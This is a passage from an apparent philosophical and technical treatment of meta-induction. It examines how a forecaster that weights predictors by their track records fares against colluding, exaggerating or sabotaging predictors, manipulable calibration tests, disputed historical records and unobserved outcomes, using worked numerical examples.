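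Their guarantee also assumes that each predictor regards the rounds as independent. Suppose analyst A thinks rain is 70% likely, and her only rival, B, has forecast rain with certainty. A believes that if B is wrong today, B's method will keep failing, but that if B is right, B will be unbeatable. A can therefore win only if it stays dry, so she reports a 0% chance of rain. The independence assumption is awkward for meta-induction because the forecaster keeps records on the grounds that past success may indicate future success. A predictor that draws the same conclusion about its rivals may have a reason to lie.

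### Collusion and outside interests

Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that incentive-compatible updates also withstand collusion, in the sense that no group can increase the sum of its members' expected weights by lying. A NIPS referee suspected that this might fail if the weights had to add up to 1. Another problem is that each expected weight in the sum is calculated from that member's own belief.

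Suppose two newsletters with equal weights belong to the same publisher, and their analysts think rain is 90% and 50% likely. If the newsletters report these probabilities, their squared losses add up to 0.26 if it rains and 1.06 if it doesn't. If both report 0.7, the totals are 0.18 and 0.98. Their combined loss is 0.08 lower whether or not it rains, so the publisher gains weight, including under the Weighted-Score Update. The forecaster's average for that day is the same as with honest reports, but the forecaster can no longer learn which analyst is better.

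Predictors may also care about things other than weight. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike being surprised by rain. Under squared loss, this exaggeration increases the expected loss by only 0.2², or 0.04.

Under squared loss, a small exaggeration adds little to a predictor's expected loss, because the expected penalty is the square of the exaggeration. Suppose an analyst owns the shares she recommends, and raising her forecast by d brings her a benefit worth gd points of loss. Her net gain is gd − d², which is highest when d is g/2. Any outside interest, however small, makes some exaggeration worthwhile. Whoever uses the forecasts can reduce the exaggeration by making weight more valuable to her, for instance by paying predictors in proportion to their weight. If each point of loss matters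 twice as much to her, she exaggerates half as much. Craig Boutilier studied this problem in 2012 for experts with a stake in the decision their forecasts will influence.

### Why a saboteur still lies

All these rules penalize lies by reducing the liar's weight, which deters only predictors that want weight for its own sake. A malicious predictor will accept that loss if it values the damage more. It can tell the truth while its weight is low and lie once it is high, as in the attacks on multiplicative weights.

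The guarantee relative to predictors' true beliefs is then useless. If one predictor is a saboteur that knows every outcome but always lies, and the only other is the weather service that is right on 70% of days, the forecaster loses at least 0.3 points a day on average. The saboteur's beliefs never lose a point, so the forecaster's regret relative to them grows without limit.

The regret bound for the Weighted-Score Update still protects the forecaster from the saboteur's reports, because it holds whatever the predictors' motives are. With two predictors and 10,000 rounds, the forecaster loses at most 167 points more than the weather service. Exponential weights with a tuned learning rate lowers that limit to 59, so it gives a better guarantee to a forecaster that fears sabotage more than exaggeration.

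## What a good record cannot show

A limit of 59 points over 10,000 days is reassuring only if every point is worth the same. Anyone who relies on it also assumes that copying a predictor would have brought the same success, that success comes from knowledge, and that people can see and agree on how each event turned out. A deceptive predictor can exploit any of these assumptions and still have an excellent record.

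### Mistakes on expensive days

Suppose an investor stakes 1 euro on each of 990 days and 200 euros on each of 10 other days, and loses the stake whenever a tip is wrong. Analyst X is right on all the 1-euro days and wrong on all the 200-euro days. Analyst Y is wrong on a random 20% of days. X has a success rate of 99% and Y has one of 80%, but the investor would lose 2,000 of the 2,990 euros staked by following X and, on average, about 598 by following Y.

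The investor can correct for this by multiplying each loss in the record by that day's stake. X then loses 67% of the money staked and Y about 20%. But the regret bounds assumed losses between 0 and 1, and the weighted losses go up to 200. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* notes that the usual bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss. For two predictors and 1,000 days, the bound for exponential weights becomes 200 × √(1,000 × ln 2 / 2), or about 3,700 euros. This is more than the 2,990 euros he stakes in total, so the bound guarantees nothing.

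He gets a better bound by using each day's own stake in the proof. The term η²/8, which limited the effect of one round, becomes η²s²/8 for a round with stake s. Regret is then at most (ln m)/η + ηS/8, where S is the sum of the squared stakes. The best learning rate, √(8 ln m / S), gives a bound of √(S ln m / 2). Here S is 990 + 10 × 200² = 400,990, so the bound is about 373 euros.

The table shows what happens if the expensive days come last and Y is wrong on 198 cheap days and two expensive ones. Under exponential weights, the investor splits each stake between the two tips.

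| Method | Loss in euros |
|---|---|
| Always follow X | 2,000 |
| Exponential weights, ignoring stakes | 2,010 |
| Exponential weights, losses multiplied by stakes | 853 |
| Always follow Y | 598 |

The bound of 373 is still 12% of the money staked. A game of only 22 rounds with equal stakes would give the same percentage, so the ten high-stakes days make 1,000 days of results little more informative than 22 equally staked rounds. The investor can lower the bound by spreading his money more evenly. If he stakes 20 euros on each of 100 days instead of 200 on each of ten, the bound falls to about 119.

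To set the learning rate, he must know the sum of the squared stakes in advance. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* describes two rules, AdaHedge and FlipFlop, that behave the same way when all the losses are multiplied by a constant, so he doesn't need to know the scale of his stakes. It also describes Prod, whose bound depends on the best predictor's squared losses instead of on all the squared stakes. This helps in long games if the best predictor seldom fails on days with high stakes. But the bound is never less than 4 ln m times the largest stake, which comes to 555 euros here.

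Weighting by stakes gives the investor no warning before the first expensive mistake. If he stakes most of his savings on one day, a deceptive analyst can be honest until that day and then lie. The investor can make this harder by keeping his stakes secret, so that the analyst doesn't know which day to choose. If X had told ten lies on random days, the investor would have lost about 30 euros on average by following X, instead of 2,000.

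### What following a predictor would have brought

A forecaster using imitate-the-best against two systematic deceivers has a large regret toward both. But it would have scored zero if it had followed deceiver A in every round. Ordinary regret compares the forecaster's score with a score it could not have earned by following the deceiver.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the comparison behind ordinary regret as a peculiar one. The adversary reacts to the choices the forecaster really made, while the forecaster secretly makes different ones. They propose a measure called *policy regret* instead. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the choices x₁ to xₜ. For each predictor y, the two measures subtract different totals from the forecaster's loss:

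- Ordinary regret subtracts the sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y), which changes only the latest choice.
- Policy regret subtracts the sum of fₜ(y, …, y), the loss from following y from the start, including all reactions.

The table applies both measures to earlier examples with the deceivers A and B. Each measure uses the predictor that gives the highest regret.

| Rule and pool, 1,000 rounds | Forecaster's loss | Lowest loss of any predictor | Lowest loss from always following one | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
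|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best; A and B | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Simple regret weighting; A and B | 516 | 500 | 1,000 | 16 | −484 |
| Avoidance rule; A, B and the 70% weather service | 353 | 38 | 300 | 315 | 53 |

Policy regret is a fairer measure of the avoidance rule, whose only real loss came from the 76 days it spent testing the deceivers. But a rule can have zero policy regret and still perform badly. Imitate-the-best is wrong every time, yet it has zero policy regret because following either deceiver throughout would have been just as bad.

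Low ordinary regret can be even more misleading. Suppose that once a customs officer relies on a certain informant, the smugglers change their methods and every informant is wrong from then on. The officer's regret stops growing if he keeps relying on that informant, because the others do equally badly. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm with low regret in such a case has only made its competitors look bad and hasn't learned to choose well.

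If neither the weather service nor the weather reacts to the forecaster, always following the service would have produced exactly the service's record. Ordinary regret toward the service therefore keeps its usual meaning, whatever A and B do. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts, which is too strong for a pool that contains both deceivers and honest predictors.

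A forecaster can't guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with a short argument, given here for a forecaster that follows one of m predictors in each round:

1. In the first round, the forecaster must follow some predictor y with a probability of at least 1/m.
2. Nobody loses anything in the first round. If the forecaster followed y, every choice loses a full point in all later rounds. Otherwise, no choice ever loses anything.
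3. After n rounds, the forecaster's expected loss is at least (n − 1)/m.
4. If it had followed any other predictor from the start, it would have lost nothing.

Ordinary regret is zero in this game because, within each round, all choices lose the same amount. The forecaster cannot know in advance which first choice is the fatal one. Something similar can happen when a source never again speaks to an officer who ignored her first tip.

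The proof requires an adversary that never forgets the first round. If the adversary reacts only to the last k choices, the forecaster can limit its policy regret by choosing in blocks. It picks a predictor, follows it for τ rounds, and gives the average loss over the block to an ordinary bandit algorithm such as Exp3 as a single result. If τ is greater than k, earlier choices can affect only the first k rounds of each block. For Exp3, the policy regret after n rounds is then at most about

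(k + 1)(7m ln m)^(1/3) n^(2/3),

which grows more slowly than n.

Suppose A and B each lie whenever the forecaster followed them the day before. If the forecaster tries A for just one day after following someone else, A is right and looks trustworthy. In a block of 35 days, A is right on the first day and wrong on the other 34, so the forecaster soon prefers the weather service. (It could also switch between A and B every day and always be right, but policy regret doesn't compare it with a course that switches so often.)

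Blocks make learning slow. With three predictors and a memory of one round, the bound is about 0.06 points per round after a million rounds, but 0.42 after 2,500. An investor who chooses once each trading day would get almost no guarantee from it in ten years. The bound also gets worse as the adversary's memory gets longer, although a forecaster that knows the memory's length, k, can reduce this effect by ignoring the first k results of each block.

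### Passing a test without knowing anything

Forecasts are *calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, it should rain on about 40% of the days given a 40% chance of rain. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that someone who forecasts the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run. Calibration therefore looks like a reasonable test of expertise.

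An easier test would require only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. Anyone can pass it by forecasting 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one. These forecasts repeat the previous day's weather, so their total differs from the number of wet days by at most one. They aren't calibrated, because it won't always rain on the days with a 100% forecast.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated. The forecaster has to choose the forecasts partly at random, because with a fixed rule it could rain whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and stay dry otherwise, and the forecasts would not be calibrated.

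Later results cover much broader classes of tests. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) calls a test *manipulable* if a predictor can choose its theory at random in a way that is likely to pass the test whatever happens. According to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013), Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a test is manipulable if it uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, and is likely to pass someone who knows the true probabilities. Shmaya extended the result in 2008 to practically every such test, including those that give a verdict only after infinitely many events.

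The core of the argument is a game between nature, which chooses the process that generates the events, and a predictor that announces a theory and wants to pass:

1. Suppose the test passes a true theory at least 95% of the time, whatever the true process is.
2. If nature had to reveal its process first, the predictor could announce that process and pass with a probability of at least 95%. This is true even if nature chooses by lottery and reveals only the odds, because a lottery over processes is itself a process.
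3. By the minimax theorem, going first is no disadvantage in such a game if both sides may randomise. The predictor therefore has a lottery over theories that passes with a probability of almost 95% against every process.
4. Some processes fix every event in advance. The lottery must work against these too, so it passes with almost 95% probability on every possible sequence of events.

The theorem needs some technical conditions, which hold, for example, if the tester announces each pass after a finite number of events.

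Suppose a predictor is tested on a single day's rain forecast. The predictor passes if it gives at least a 50% chance of rain and it rains, or less than 50% and the day stays dry. Someone who knows the true probability passes at least half the time. Someone who knows nothing can toss a coin, forecast 100% on heads and 0% on tails, and also pass half the time, whether it rains or not.

A penalty doesn't help the tester either. Suppose she pays 10 euros for a theory, charges 100 if it fails, and uses a test that a true theory fails 5% of the time. An informed predictor expects to earn 5 euros. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant predictor can pass with 94% probability however the events turn out. That gives an expected gain of 4 euros, so even an extremely cautious charlatan would accept the contract.

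Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that a predictor cannot manipulate by choosing its theory by lottery. The predictor must hand over a complete theory, including what it would forecast after histories that never happen. For every lottery, there are sequences of events on which the predictor is certain to fail. But these sequences are numerous only in a topological sense, which has little bearing on how likely they are. For instance, sequences in which the share of heads settles toward a fixed value are rare in this sense, although a fair coin is certain to produce one. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that the test is likely to reject an ignorant predictor.

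Other ways out limit what the true process may be:

- *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* describes a test that works if the order of the events doesn't affect their probability.
- Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, require the predictor to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. Their test works for the kinds of process that statisticians normally use, but not if any theory is allowed.
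- Stewart lets true experts fail in cases that the tester considers improbable beforehand.

Someone hiring a weather forecaster can reasonably make such assumptions, but Schurz can't use them in an answer to Hume.

Meta-induction is less vulnerable to empty expertise than these results suggest, because it compares losses and doesn't reward calibration by itself. Suppose it rains every other day. One predictor always says 50%, and another says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one. *Calibeating* measures calibration error by the average squared difference between each forecast and the frequency of rain on days with that forecast. The first predictor has an error of 0 and the second has an error of 0.01, so the less useful predictor is better calibrated. But their average squared losses are 0.25 and 0.01, so a forecaster using regret weighting would soon rely on the second.

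### Testing experts against each other

*On comparison of expert* (2017) argues for comparing experts, partly because a tester who rejects an expert must then rely on something else, even if only her own intuition. A comparison can also reveal ignorance that no test of a single predictor could. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides each morning whether the chance of rain is 90% or 10%. Someone who can't see the coin and always says 50% gives the correct probability, given what they know. But a rival who can see the coin says 90% or 10%, which is much more informative.

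*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a *cross-calibration* test. The tester groups the days by the combination of forecasts the predictors made and checks how often it rained in each group. On days when one predictor says 50% and the other says 90%, the frequency of rain can't match both forecasts. If it rains on about 90% of those days, the first predictor fails, even if it passes the ordinary calibration test.

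A predictor that knows the true probabilities is certain to pass this test in the long run, whatever the others do. A false predictor can pass alongside it only if their forecasts are close on all but a finite number of days. Feinberg and Stewart prove that any strategy a false predictor uses therefore fails for all but a small set of true processes, where "small" again has only its topological meaning. In a stricter version of the test, two false predictors can't both pass, except on a small set of event sequences, even if no predictor knows the true probabilities. However, the stricter version also fails some predictors that do know them.

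Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a tester can identify the informed predictor of two with any desired reliability in a fixed, finite time. They compare how much probability each gave to the events that happened. Suppose the true chance of rain today is p and a false predictor says f. Today's events multiply the ratio of the false predictor's probability to the true one's by f/p if it rains and by (1 − f)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. The expected factor is

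p × f/p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)/(1 − p) = 1,

whatever f is. The false predictor can't make the ratio grow on average, so the probability that it ever gets 20 times ahead is at most 1/20. The predictor that sees the coin, on the other hand, gets 20 times ahead of the one that always says 50% after about eight days on average.

The minimax argument fails here because there is a second predictor. With only one predictor, announcing the average of all the processes in nature's lottery counts as telling the truth. But a rival that knows which process nature drew will do better than a predictor that announces the average.

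A factor of 20 is the same as a difference of 3 points in total logarithmic loss, so a forecaster that weights predictors by logarithmic loss already makes this comparison. The comparison can't distinguish an expert from someone who repeats the expert's forecasts, so the predictors must announce their forecasts at the same time. If none of the predictors knows the true probabilities, the comparison only shows which has done least badly.

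Echenique and Shmaya's *You won't harm me if you fool me* accepts that a false theory may pass a test. It considers a decision maker who has a theory of her own and is offered a new one. It proves that she can use a test that always passes a true theory, and passes a false one only if adopting it in place of her own would do no substantial harm. If people in a group start from different theories, some versions of the test lead them collectively to reject most new theories, including true ones, but other versions avoid this.

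Regret weighting gives a forecaster similar protection if the forecaster adds its own method to the pool. With one outside predictor and 1,000 rounds, exponential weights then limit the forecaster's total loss to about 19 points more than its own method alone would have lost.

### When people disagree about the record

Everyone in the prediction game sees the same events, but in real disputes about whom to trust, people often also disagree about what happened. According to Herodotus, King Croesus of Lydia tested seven oracles in the sixth century BC by having his envoys ask each what he was doing on a particular day. Delphi answered correctly that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze cauldron. Croesus then asked Delphi whether to attack Persia. Delphi told him that if he did, he would destroy a great empire, and he attacked and lost his own empire.

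A sceptic can object that the second prophecy was too vague to count and that we know about the first only from a historian writing about a century later. A believer can count both as successes. If each then applies imitate-the-best correctly, they will follow different predictors.

The sceptic can't reject the story on the grounds that oracles don't have such powers, because that conclusion comes from induction, which the record is supposed to justify. If the sceptic accepts all the testimony instead, the best record may belong to an oracle. A forecaster with a complete and agreed record doesn't face this choice, but nobody has such a record of the distant past.

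Some disagreements about outcomes don't affect which predictor has the better record. Suppose two farmers compare the 70% weather service with an almanac over 1,000 days and dispute the outcome of 60 of them. On the other 940 days, the service was right 658 times and the almanac 470 times, a lead of 188. Each disputed day can change the lead by at most one, so the service stays at least 128 ahead however they settle the dispute. In general, the farmers can count only the undisputed days and trust the ranking if the lead is greater than the number of disputed days.

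A good record on undisputed days doesn't help us choose between science and a predictor that departs from it only for a few miracles. Both have the same record on those days, so the choice depends on the disputed ones. Few religious believers reject induction in daily life, so this predictor is a more realistic rival to science than one that always predicts the opposite of what induction recommends.

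In *Hume's problem solved*, Schurz argues that people should accept surprising testimony only if the events are reproducible and there are many independent witnesses. He knows of no religious testimony that meets these conditions. Both are sensible for healing methods and stock tips, where errors and wishful thinking are common. But a miracle that supposedly happened once can't meet the reproducibility condition, however good the testimony. If someone suspended judgement and left out the disputed days, the two records would be tied.

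Schurz also suggests looking for other traces that the event should have left. A nation that camped in a desert for forty years, for example, should have left remains for archaeologists to find. This seems more promising because it can let both sides check a disputed event. But deciding which traces to expect again requires assumptions about how the world works. Two people who share a record can use meta-induction to decide what to conclude from it, but they can't use it to agree on the record in the first place.

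### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes a predictor's errors are missing from its record because nobody learns the outcome. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lorries carry contraband, and a customs officer searches only the 20 that predictor X flags. All 20 carry contraband, so X's visible record is perfect. Predictor Y flags the same 20 and 40 others, of which 25 carry contraband. The officer doesn't search those 40, so Y's visible record is perfect too. But X missed 30 lorries carrying contraband, while Y made only 20 errors, missing 5 and wrongly flagging 15.

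The officer can find this out by also searching a random tenth of the other 980 lorries and multiplying the number of mistakes he finds by ten. On average, he will find three mistakes by X and two by Y, which gives the correct totals of 30 and 20. With such small numbers, luck could easily make Y appear to have made more mistakes than X, so he needs to repeat this over many thousands of lorries.

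Random checks are often impossible. A government's decisions have visible results, but nobody learns what would have happened under the opposition's proposals. Suppose the government builds a railway every year, the opposition always recommends a road, and each railway brings a moderate benefit. The public sees the same record whether the roads would have been much better or much worse.

Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an observer can tell which of a decision maker and an adviser is better informed when only the result of the chosen decision is visible. One of them knows everything the other does, plus something that would lead to better decisions. The observer scores each round using the decision, the advice and the visible result, then picks a winner by the average score. Both sides know how the scoring works and care only about winning.

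If two sides choose at the same time, some scoring rule identifies the better-informed one in the long run, even if the decisions they face change from round to round. If one side sees the other's choice first, no such rule works in general. This makes politicians harder to judge by track record, because an opposition usually responds to what the government has already decided. An exception is when each decision is whether to accept a risky project or stay with a safe option, where a suitable rule exists if the adviser speaks first, but not if the decision maker does.

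If the two sides both recommended what they thought best, the observer couldn't tell from the record whether following the adviser would have been better. When they try to win under a suitable scoring rule, they choose differently, and their choices reveal what they know.

A decision maker that tries to win the test may make bad decisions. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions. Choosing between the options at random already achieves half. Any rule that shows the public who would govern better therefore also gives the current government a reason to govern badly.

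The owner of a company in the same position can also toss a coin whenever the manager and an adviser disagree, follow whichever wins, and compare the results. But the company then follows the worse of the two in half of these cases, which is acceptable for routine purchases but not for a decision that could bankrupt it.
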